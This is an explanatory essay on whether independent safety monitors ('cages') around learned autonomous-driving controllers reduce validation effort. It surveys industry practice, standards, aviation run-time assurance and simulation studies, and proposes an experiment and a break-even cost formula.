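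The evaluator is also part of the cage. If Alpamayo misclassifies a pale truck as sky and the evaluator accepts its output, the conventional system doesn't take over, and only a separate function such as automatic emergency braking could still stop the car. NVIDIA gives no figure for how often the evaluator wrongly accepts Alpamayo's output.

NVIDIA lists "verifiable guardrails" for the AI and validation at scale as two separate requirements for a robotaxi. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, describes the validation, which starts from a target of no more than one death in 10⁷ to 10⁸ hours of driving. By the failure-free formula, testing this directly at 95% confidence would take 30 million to 300 million hours, or 3.4 to 34 years for a thousand cars driving day and night. Topan and colleagues therefore break the target into narrower requirements and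 test each one with recorded driving, simulation and, after release, data from customers' cars.

One of their examples limits needless emergency braking at high speed to one event in 10,000 hours. Demonstrating this takes about 30,000 hours without a false alarm. They consider replaying recorded sensor data sufficient, because any false trigger counts as a failure, so nobody has to simulate what the car would have done next.

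In another example, a driverless car's cameras are allowed to make an obstacle error that matters for a lane change at most once in 10,000 hours. That limit is at least a thousand times the rate at which the whole vehicle is allowed to cause a death, so nearly all of these errors must turn out not to be fatal. A second driving system could prevent some of the deaths, but many errors would be harmless anyway because the neighbouring lane happens to be empty. Topan and colleagues give the figures as illustrations and don't derive one from the other. They also don't describe any reduction in test hours for a vehicle with a parallel safety system.

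They describe how engineers testing how a car behaves at junctions can pick the relevant scenes out of 60,000 hours of recordings and simulate only those, which can reduce the cost of simulation by orders of magnitude. A manufacturer can do this with or without a safety cage.

The independent results for these systems don't isolate what the second driving system contributes. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* reports that Euro NCAP, Europe's independent vehicle safety programme, named the CLA its best performer of 2025. That score covers crash protection and driver assistance. The inspection company TÜV Rheinland also assessed NVIDIA's plans for managing the safety of a driverless system, but not how the system drives.

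The CLA's system is also only Level 2, so a human driver has to supervise it at all times. Soares reports in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* that Mercedes-Benz has announced an S-Class for future robotaxi services that will run both kinds of software. Without a driver to correct mistakes, the S-Class will need much stronger evidence than the CLA, even if the cage is the same.

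### Waymo's check on planned paths

Waymo's learned driver generates *trajectories*, the paths the car could follow over the next few seconds. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" then verifies them. Waymo doesn't say what the car does when the layer rejects a trajectory, or how often this happens.

It is also unclear how separate the layer is. Waymo derives its driver from a large network called the Waymo Foundation Model, which produces a list of objects and a map of the road as well as trajectories. Waymo says these outputs allow safety checks while the car is driving, and that the model also produces signals for validating trajectories. A layer that relied only on these outputs and signals would miss any truck the model missed. Waymo may also give the layer independent sensor data, though it doesn't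 mention any.

Waymo uses the same Foundation Model to build its automated driver, its simulator and its "Critic," which searches driving logs for mistakes. If the model represents overturned trucks badly, the driver may fail to recognise one, the simulator may never generate a realistic one and the Critic may miss the error. Driving on real roads is the best protection against such a shared weakness, because the model doesn't generate the situations the driver meets there. Waymo considers its driverless miles irreplaceable for improving the driver, and says that no amount of simulation or driving with a test driver can reproduce the same range of situations.

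In one of Waymo's examples, a vehicle is on fire ahead, but the lane past it is clear. A simple cage that checks only for free space would let the car drive past the flames. The part of the Foundation Model that interprets camera images can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn round or take another route. No rule about distance can do this, so Waymo has to test the learned driver's ability to recognise the fire and respond to it.

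Waymo tests improvements to the driver in simulation and releases them only after a safety review. The review uses twelve acceptance criteria, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025). Waymo applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles as it did to the original driver, so the onboard layer doesn't exempt a retrained driver from this analysis.

Waymo's safety record also differs between cities. In one set of results, the company reported 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles and 90% fewer in San Francisco. Chance or differences between the human benchmarks may explain part of this gap, but the gap is still a reason to be careful about applying one city's results to another.

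### Zoox's collision checker

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, is more specific about its cage. CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026) reprints the company's description, in which a collision checker uses its own perception and algorithms to examine the main system's planned trajectory and decide whether to intervene. The Next Web (2026) calls this power a veto.

Zoox still assesses the whole service before any safety-relevant change to the software, the vehicle or its operations. It estimates how many miles the fleet would drive per collision, per injury and per death, adding up the risks from driving software, hardware faults and mistakes by remote staff. The estimates must meet a target that Zoox describes as "significantly safer" than human driving.

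Zoox bases its estimate for the driving software on several kinds of test. One program searches simulated traffic for the conditions in which the car is most likely to crash, and engineers weight the results by how often the fleet meets those conditions, which is a form of importance sampling. Zoox also replays recorded drives through the new software and uses closed courses to stage situations that are hard for the sensors. It tests the software on public roads in converted test cars, with human drivers monitoring it.

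Zoox acknowledges that an overall crash rate is a poor measure of how its robotaxi handles very rare emergencies, because they hardly affect the average. It tests these emergencies separately in simulation, where the robotaxi has to perform at least as well as an ordinary human driver.

Zoox chose to rely less on road miles than Waymo, which drove millions of supervised miles before its first driverless service. In Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), Zoox vice president Qi Hommes said the company had to use analysis, simulation and data "rather than just driving a lot of miles." The reason was that its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so a human driver can't supervise it on the road. Neither Hommes nor Axios attributed the choice to the collision checker.

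Hommes added that 3 million miles of real driving now gave Zoox quite high confidence in its predictions. That distance is long enough to check predictions about minor collisions. But even without any injuries, it would fall short of the 3.9 million miles that the failure-free formula requires to show, with 95% confidence, that the robotaxi's injury rate is below that of human drivers. Showing the same for deaths would take about 100 times the distance Zoox has driven, so its claim about deaths depends almost entirely on its analysis. The Next Web notes that Zoox doesn't publish the safety figure its fleet currently achieves. Outsiders therefore can't compare the prediction with the fleet's record, or the robotaxi's safety with and without the checker.

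In 2025, Zoox recalled its vehicles because of a fault that a stopping-distance rule would not have caught. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a robotaxi that had stopped, or was moving at less than half a metre per second, could in rare cases set off without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it. A stationary car needs no distance to stop, so it would have satisfied the rule. To prevent the harm, a cage would itself have to track the person and keep the car stopped.

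NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* records another Zoox recall in 2026, for which the company sent new software to all the affected vehicles in public service on 15 July. Zoox's framework requires an updated safety case for each such safety-relevant release, even if the collision checker has not changed.

Only Mobileye among these companies claims that two separate channels need much less validation data, but it gives no measurements of how often both fail together.

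### What the industry standards ask for

The United States has no federal performance standards for automated vehicles, as Axios points out, so developers there largely decide for themselves when a vehicle is safe enough. Several industry documents guide that decision. Companies can follow them voluntarily, and regulators or customers can require them.

| Document | Edition | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
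| ISO 21448 | International standard, 2022 | Hazards from a system that works as designed but performs inadequately |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | The safety case for a complete autonomous product |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification, 2024 | The safety of AI components in road vehicles |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Technical specification, 2025 | The design, verification and validation of automated driving systems |

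ISO 21448 covers the hazards that ISO 26262 leaves out. The manufacturer looks for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun on a pale surface, and changes the design to reduce the risk. It must then evaluate the changed system in both known hazardous situations and ones not yet identified.

A cage is one such change to the design. If it reliably stops the car for pale trucks, the maker has one fewer known hazard. The search for unknown hazards, which accounts for much of the test driving, still has to cover the complete system. The cage may also add new hazards. ISO 21448 applies to emergency intervention systems as well as to automated driving, so a cage that brakes needs the same kind of evaluation. The standard's 2019 predecessor included a worked example of setting and validating an acceptable false-alarm rate for emergency braking.

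UL 4600 requires a safety case with an independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe an architecture or a number of test miles. Koopman, who proposed the malicious-controller test with colleagues, led the original drafting. A manufacturer could argue under UL 4600 that a proven cage makes some road testing unnecessary, but it would have to support every step of that argument, including the claim that the cage prevents the crashes that the omitted miles might have revealed.

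Manufacturers can most clearly get credit for a cage under the rules for components. ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, and ISO/PAS 8800 treats architectural measures, such as monitors and redundant parts, as a way to reduce the risk from an AI component's errors. A manufacturer can therefore use a cage to justify less demanding requirements for a neural network. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on the complete driving system for vehicles at Levels 3 and 4, which drive without constant human supervision. The manufacturer still needs evidence about the whole vehicle, even if the cage reduces the work needed on the network.

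ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 are less settled than a full international standard. ISO uses the PAS and TS formats for subjects that are still developing, so later editions could be more specific about how much a monitor counts as evidence.

### The UN rules of 2026

A UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

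Under these rules, an automated system has to drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer must use simulation, track tests and road trials to show that the design is sound and that the system complies with traffic law. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, and must monitor its vehicles and report on them after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the safety case must show that the system can perform the entire driving task safely. A proof that the cage stops for obstacles would cover only part of this task. Neither UN News nor GlobalAutoRegs mentions lighter requirements for vehicles with a separate monitor.

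However, the rules also contain few fixed tests that a cage could exempt a system from. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The US rule for emergency braking, by contrast, specifies each test run and what counts as a failure.

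A maker with a good cage could use this flexibility to propose replacing, for example, half of the road miles with a proof about the cage and many simulated emergencies. The authority could accept this, but the maker would first have to show that the simulator is credible. Topan and colleagues describe this as a substantial task that includes checking the simulator's code, comparing its results with physical tests and estimating the remaining uncertainty.

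A cage with separate sensors may add to the work of validating a simulator. If the controller uses cameras and the cage uses radar, the simulator has to reproduce both. If its images are excellent but its radar reflections from bridges are unrealistic, its results could support claims about the controller but would be poor evidence about the cage's false interventions.

Authorities have not yet settled how they will judge such proposals. The UN's guidance on evidence was still a draft in spring 2026 and was due to be revised for a meeting that September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The European Union's existing law on fully automated vehicles is less flexible. In the text on EUR-Lex, the European Commission requires safety documentation from manufacturers in addition to performance requirements and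 tests, so they can't simply replace the tests with an argument about a safety cage.

### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aviation has a standard specifically for safety cages, which aviation engineers call *run-time assurance*. ASTM International, a standards organisation, published F3269 in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and widened it in 2021 to aircraft systems in general. The standard describes a system that combines a complex function, which engineers can't fully verify by traditional methods, with a safety monitor and one or more recovery functions. When the monitor detects danger, a switch gives control to a recovery function.

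The monitor, the switch and the recovery functions need the level of assurance that the hazard requires, while the complex function can have less. As with ASIL decomposition, this reduction applies to a component. The aviation authority still decides what evidence it needs before it approves the aircraft.

The best-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), is older than the standard. The US Air Force introduced it on its F-16 fighters in 2014 to save pilots who lose consciousness or become disoriented. The computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started to recover immediately, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

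A simplified calculation shows how late the system can act. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees over flat ground at 250 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres of height every second. If it takes one second to roll upright, it loses that much before the pull-up begins. After subtracting gravity, about 4 g is left to bend its path upwards, along an arc with a radius of v²/(4g), or about 1,600 metres. It loses another 1,600 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 210 metres, while levelling out. The system therefore has to act at a height of about 340 metres plus a safety margin. Without the margin, it would act 2.7 seconds before impact.

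A pilot in control would almost never wait that long to pull out of such a dive, so the system rarely interrupts normal flying. Its designers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, not to impede the pilot and to avoid the collision.

The stopping-distance rule for a car works much the same way, but a car on a public road lacks most of the conditions that make Auto GCAS reliable. The ground doesn't move, and the aircraft carries a map of it. A car's cage has to detect a truck with its own sensors, and the truck may pull away or change lanes. Engineers can also measure in flight tests how sharply an F-16 pulls up, whereas a car's stopping distance depends on how slippery the road is.

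Cars in traffic also spend much of their time within two or three seconds of another vehicle, so it is harder to find a threshold that separates ordinary driving from the start of a crash. Recovery is also more dangerous for a car, because a lorry may hit it from behind once it has stopped in its lane, whereas an F-16 that pulls up climbs into air that is usually empty.

Auto GCAS also can't show how retraining a controller affects coverage, because the controller is a human pilot. It prevents only collisions with the ground, so it provides no evidence about engine failures or collisions with other aircraft.

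A slow shuttle on a fixed route in a fenced lane is closer to the aircraft's situation than a robotaxi in city traffic is, so a regulator could reasonably give the shuttle's braking cage more credit.

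## Which test results would show that a cage reduces the effort?

A regulator who wants to give credit for a cage needs to know how much testing it saves. No published study appears to have measured this by validating the same automated vehicle twice, once with a cage and once without. The existing comparisons instead measure crashes, learning or the number of tasks in a development plan.

### Two simulations of motorway driving

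In *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages* (2019), Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues trained two neural networks to follow another car on a simulated motorway. The networks learned to imitate the simulator's built-in driver from two hours of driving on dry roads. The "deep" network had three layers of 50 neurons. The "shallow" one had a single layer of 10, and the researchers left it untuned so that the cage would have mistakes to correct.

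The cage had two rules. One used the *time headway*, which is the gap to the car in front divided by the following car's speed. The other used the *time to collision*, which is the gap divided by how fast it is closing. Each rule set a minimum level of braking that rose as the time got shorter, and the cage increased the braking if the network braked less than that. The cage needs the headway rule as well because a car can follow very closely at the same speed as the one in front. The gap isn't closing, so the time to collision doesn't show the danger, but the car could crash if the one in front brakes.

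Each test lasted ten hours, with varying grip on the road. About once an hour, the car in front braked hard, which neither network's training had included.

| Network | Cage | Crashes | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | On | 0 | 0 |
| Shallow | Off | 6 | None possible |
| Shallow | On | 0 | 360 |
| Shallow, retrained | On | 0 | 198 |

The cage clearly reduced crashes in this setting. If it had made no difference, there would have been only a 1 in 64 chance of all six crashes happening in the run without it. However, ten crash-free hours are weak evidence of safety. By the failure-free formula, they rule out only rates above one crash every 3.3 hours, at 95% confidence.

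The intervention counts are also hard to interpret, because each intervention is a single control step of 0.04 seconds. The 360 interventions add up to 14.4 seconds of braking, perhaps in only a few emergencies, so we can't tell from the fall to 198 how many fewer hazardous situations the retrained network created. The cage did save some development work, because its braking commands served as training examples that no human had to label.

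Kuutti and colleagues say that developers can relax the validation requirements on the network if they can validate the cage to a high standard. They didn't test this claim. All their runs lasted ten hours, so the amount of testing was the same with and without the cage, and only the number of crashes could differ.

The task was also much easier than ordinary driving. The road was straight, and the only other vehicle was a car in front driving at 17 to 40 metres per second, so the cage never had to deal with a stalled truck. TheAI network and cage both received exact distances and speeds from the simulator, which meant the test didn't include a radar failing to report a vehicle.

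In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (2021), Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah used the same cage for a different purpose, to train controllers by reinforcement learning. The cage braked whenever a controller came too close, and the controller received a small penalty each time. They switched the cage off for every test, so the results are for the controllers alone.

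The controller trained without the cage crashed 30 times during training, while the one trained with it never crashed. Both then completed 120 tests of up to five minutes each without a crash. Neither controller was clearly safer in these tests. The one trained with the cage had a longer minimum headway, at 1.69 seconds compared with 1.53, but its closest approach was 13.4 metres, compared with 15.3 for the other.

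The difference was much larger for a constrained model, a smaller network with one hidden layer and no memory of earlier moments. It crashed in all 120 tests when trained without the cage and in none when trained with it, although its headway once fell to 0.79 seconds. The researchers also trained the car in front to provoke collisions. The version trained with the cage still avoided them, while the version trained without it kept crashing.

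This is good evidence that a cage can help a weak controller learn. These controllers also drove safely after the cage was removed, which is some evidence against the worry that a controller trained with a cage will rely on it. But training penalized them for triggering the cage and rewarded them for keeping a two-second gap, so a controller trained with different rewards might behave differently.

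The 120 crashes avoided don't represent any saving in validation, because no developer would pay to validate a controller that crashes in every test. A cage that engineers use only in training also adds nothing to the safety argument for the released car, which the maker has to validate like any other car without a cage.

### What aviation has counted

The closest thing to a comparison of effort is a report for NASA by Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020), *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*. They planned the development of a hypothetical electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. In one version, engineers develop the automatic landing software to the full standard. In the other, a monitor switches from that software to a simpler control mode, flown by a highly trained pilot, if the aircraft approaches an unsafe state.

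Peterson and colleagues then counted the activities that aviation standards would require for each version, such as reviewing requirements or checking test procedures.

| Stage | Activities without the monitor | Activities with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| First release, moderate assurance | 990 | 958 |
| First release, strictest assurance | 1,134 | 1,093 |
| One update, strictest assurance | 508 | 82 |

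For the first release, the monitor reduces the effort by only 3% to 4%. The landing software needs fewer activities because it only has to meet a lower standard. But the monitor adds 55 activities at the moderate level, and the simpler control mode still needs full treatment. Integrating the parts takes "essentially identical" work in both versions.

The monitor saves 84% on an update to the landing software. Advocates of cages hope for this recurring saving. ASTM (2021) also lists lower costs from rapid redesign, during and after certification, as a benefit of run-time assurance.

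The large saving depends on the assumption that engineers don't have to recheck the monitor, because its limits follow from how the aircraft flies and not from the landing software. This assumption is reasonable if the monitor can prevent every dangerous action the software might take, but much less reasonable for a car whose cage can only brake.

An activity is also a poor unit of effort, because reviewing a document counts the same as completing a long series of tests. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that working out the monitor's limits will take substantial effort and recommend a study to measure it. They also suggest investigating the break-even point, at which the monitor has saved as much effort as it required.

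Effort can be measured in hours instead of activities. *Formal Verification Tool Evaluation For Unmanned Aircraft Containing Complex Functions*, by Herencia-Zapana, Lopez and colleagues, reports the time it took to check seven requirements for a drone's safety monitor and produce 30 test cases. The monitor detects when the drone leaves its permitted area. The traditional method took 25 hours, 20 of them spent writing test cases by hand. A method based on formal logic took 19 hours, because software generated the test cases in under a minute.

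Verifying 50 requirements would take an estimated 179 hours with the traditional method and 87 with the formal one. Both methods verify a monitor, so the figures can't show whether having a monitor saves work. They do show that a company could fairly easily record how many hours it spends verifying a cage. The main engineer in the experiment knew the traditional tool well and had little experience of formal methods, so the hours partly reflect that engineer's skills.

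In *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, NASA researchers Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) suggest comparing how much a safety measure, such as a monitor, reduces risk with how difficult and expensive it is to assure. They leave defining and validating the necessary metrics to future work.

### The missing experiment

Kuutti and colleagues kept the amount of testing fixed and compared the number of crashes. An experiment on effort has to fix the safety claim instead and compare the effort needed to establish it with and without a cage.

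Suppose two teams must show, with 95% confidence, that a car has fewer than one injury crash per million miles in a particular city. Both teams receive the same car with the same controller, and one adds a cage. Each team looks for the evidence that takes the least effort to gather and that an independent assessor will accept. A direct test takes 3 million miles without an injury crash, but either team may propose a method that takes less effort.

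Both teams need to be able to use the same testing methods. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten ways to reduce road testing, including simulation, choosing more demanding routes and using prior evidence. Only one of the ten, which splits the safety target between redundant channels, requires anything like a cage. If the team with the cage used simulation and the other team tested only on the road, a reduction in effort that came from simulation might appear to come from the cage.

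With only one team on each side, a difference of 20% could mean that one team was more skilled. The experimenters could reduce this problem by having the teams swap roles and repeat the work with a second controller.

#### Deciding when to stop

Before it starts, each team has to state how far it will drive and how many crashes it will allow. Betschinske and colleagues explain that a team whose vehicle fails can't simply extend the test, because that makes it easier for an unsafe vehicle to pass.

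For example, a car that averages exactly one injury crash per million miles has a 5% chance of completing 3 million miles without one. Suppose a team that has one crash in that distance may continue to 4.74 million miles and pass if there isn't another. The car's chance of passing rises to 7.6%, so the team no longer has the 95% confidence it claims. The team could have planned from the start to drive 4.74 million miles and allow one crash, but then it would have had to drive the full distance even without a crash.

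The same rule has to apply to tests of the cage, because a team that keeps adding staged emergencies until the coverage figure looks good enough will overestimate how well the cage works.

#### Counting the whole cost

The experimenters should record engineers' hours, road miles, computing time and money separately, then combine them using prices they set beforehand. The cost of the cage includes its extra sensors and the work of choosing its thresholds and verifying its code. It also includes staging hazardous situations, testing the handover between cage and controller, and driving the many ordinary miles it takes to find false interventions. Failed tests and the redesigns that follow them count too.

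Even a simple system can need many tests of how its parts interact. When Neogi and colleagues tested software that tells a drone's autopilot to hover or land in an emergency, they identified more than 90,000 possible test cases. They reduced these to 472 relevant failures and then to 92 distinct cases. Deciding which cases to leave out is part of the testing effort, even though the number of tests run doesn't include it.

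#### Testing several versions

The experiment should include at least five successive versions of the controller, because the largest savings are supposed to come with updates. At least one update should change how the car behaves, for example by making it swerve around stopped vehicles, instead of only correcting mistakes.

After each update, the team with the cage has to decide which earlier results remain valid. Betschinske and colleagues found no established method for adjusting an earlier system's probabilities when those probabilities depend on the system itself. The team may reuse the old coverage figure, but it has to make that decision before anyone knows whether the figure is still right.

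#### Checking the answer

Finally, the experimenters need a large *held-out test*, a test of the complete car that neither team can use when preparing its claim. It is used only to check whether the evidence that took less effort to gather led to the right conclusion, so the work of running it doesn't count towards either team's effort.

Ten million miles would be a useful minimum test for each version. A car exactly at the limit would average 10 injury crashes over that distance, and the experimenters could reject the claim if there were 16 or more. They would then wrongly reject a car at the limit about 5% of the time, and correctly reject a car with twice the permitted crash rate 84% of the time.

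Testing five versions with two teams would take 100 million miles, or about six months of driving by Waymo's whole fleet at its 2026 pace. Half of those miles would be driven without a cage that might have prevented injuries, which would be hard to justify on public roads. The experimenters could instead treat a good simulator as the real world. The teams would pay a set price for each simulated "road" mile, and only the experimenters could run the held-out test. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a thousand computers running in real time would complete the 100 million miles in about 20 weeks.

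A simulated experiment would show whether the reasoning about a cage leads to true conclusions in a setting where someone can check them. It couldn't show whether real radar reflections or icy roads would produce the same coverage. The experimenters could test that on a smaller scale with a slow shuttle in a fenced lane, which would expose fewer people to danger.

### What the results would mean

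Researchers already have ways to measure safety. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), for instance, assesses a monitor by how much safety it adds, how much danger remains and how much it reduces the system's availability. The experiment has to measure testing effort as well, and track all of these measures across versions.

The table describes the readings for the car with the cage, compared with the car without one.

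| Outcome | Total effort | Coverage across versions | False interventions | Crashes in the held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less effort and a confirmed claim | Lower, including the cage's own costs | Stays at or above the figure in the claim | Within the permitted rate | Consistent with the claim for every version |
| A safer car but equal effort | About the same | High, but the team still needs as much system testing | Few, and rarely harmful | Clearly fewer than without the cage |
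| Effort moved from controller to cage | About the same, with fewer hours on the controller and more on the cage | Adequate only because the team keeps measuring it or adjusting the cage | Within the permitted rate after a long search | Similar with and without the cage |
| More effort | Higher | Changes with each version, so the team has to repeat the tests | Frequent enough to require redesigns | Consistent with the claim, but at a higher cost |
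| Less effort but a false claim | Lower | Falls below the assumed figure after an update | May also be more common than the team estimated | More than the claim allows |

Only the first outcome supports the claim that a cage makes testing easier. The last is the most dangerous, because without the held-out test it would look the same as the first. The team would have spent less, the cage would have passed its old tests, and the assessor would have accepted the claim.

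In the simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, for example, the crash rate was 63% higher than an old coverage figure would have predicted. A held-out test has to be long enough to detect an error of this size. If the team predicted a rate exactly at the limit and the real rate was 63% higher, a test of 10 million miles would detect the error only a little more than half the time. A test of about 30 million miles would detect it roughly 90% of the time.

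The experimenters also need to know what the cage did in each crash. If it didn't brake, or braked too late, coverage is the likely problem. If it braked when the road ahead was clear and a lorry hit the car from behind, the team underestimated the harm from false interventions. If neither happened, the crash may have begun with a fault in the brakes or another shared part. Each cause would require a different change to the safety argument, and the total number of crashes doesn't show which cause was responsible.

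Coverage can also fall when the controller improves, so a drop refutes the claim only if the team relied on the earlier coverage figure and the final crash rate is now too high.

### How many updates before the cage pays for itself?

A cage usually costs more at the start, so whether it saves effort depends on how many times the maker updates the controller. Let S0 be the cost of the first system test without a cage and R0 the cost of testing again after an update. With a cage, the corresponding costs are S1 and R1, and K is the cost of verifying the cage itself. After N updates, the total costs are:

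**without a cage: S0 + N × R0**

**with a cage: K + S1 + N × R1**

Setting the two equal gives the number of updates at which the cage breaks even:

**N = (K + S1 − S0) / (R0 − R1)**

As an invented example, suppose S0 is 100, S1 is 80, K is 40, R0 is 20 and R1 is 15, in any unit of effort. The cage adds 20 to the effort for the first release and saves 5 at each update, so both totals reach 180 after four updates. From the fifth update onwards, the car with the cage requires less total effort.

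This assumes the maker can keep using the original coverage figure. If the maker has to measure coverage again for each version, R1 should include that effort.

| Cost of measuring coverage after each update | Total retest cost with the cage | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 4 updates |
| 3 | 18 | 10 updates |
| 4 | 19 | 20 updates |
| 5 | 20 | Never |
| 10 | 25 | Never, and the cage costs 5 more with every update |

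A little extra effort can therefore eliminate the whole advantage. In this example, measuring coverage again must take less than 5 units of effort, a twentieth of the original system test. A maker with a trustworthy simulator that takes little effort to run might manage that, but one who has to find new hazardous situations by driving almost certainly couldn't.

The result also depends on S1 being lower than S0. If the assessor requires the same system test with or without a cage, S1 is 100 and the cage adds 40 to the first release. Even if the maker never has to measure coverage again, it then needs eight updates to break even.

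#### The cost of failed tests

The formula can also be unfair to the cage, because it leaves out the cost of starting again after a crash during the test.

Suppose a full test takes 100 units of effort, with or without a cage. Without a cage, the car crashes at a quarter of the permitted rate, but it still has a 53% chance of crashing before it completes the test. If a cage prevents nine out of ten of those crashes and causes no new ones, the chance falls to 7%.

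If the team starts again after every crash, the average effort is about 149 without the cage and 104 with it. Adding 40 for the cage gives 144, so the cage reduces the total effort even before the first update. The calculation leaves out the effort of investigating each crash, and including it would favour the cage further. It also assumes that the redesign after a crash doesn't make the car safer, which probably exaggerates the number of repeats without a cage.

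This is the most convincing way for a cage to shorten a road test under the ordinary statistical rules. The assessor doesn't have to accept fewer miles or multiply two separate measurements. But it helps only if the controller alone is likely to fail the test. If the uncaged car's rate were a hundredth of the permitted rate, it would already have a 97% chance of passing, and avoiding the rare failure would save far less than 40.

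#### Real counts and a changing cage

Based on the NASA report's figures for the strictest assurance, using the monitor requires fewer activities from the start. After four updates, the total is 3,166 activities without the monitor and 1,421 with it. Even if engineers repeated all 64 activities for the monitor at every update, the total with it would rise only to 1,677.

Those figures are strong evidence for using monitors where most of the effort goes into developing and checking software. They are inconclusive for cars, because the count doesn't include a separate activity for measuring how many of a new controller's mistakes the monitor catches. For a learned driving system, that task alone could take more effort than all the others in an update combined.

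If the maker replaces the cage's radar or rewrites its rules, it has to repeat some or all of the work counted in K. With K at 40 and a saving of 5 per update, the cage has to stay the same for eight updates to save as much effort as one full verification takes. A learned monitor that engineers recreate every time they retrain the controller would reduce the total effort in this example only if recreating and validating it took less than 5 each time.
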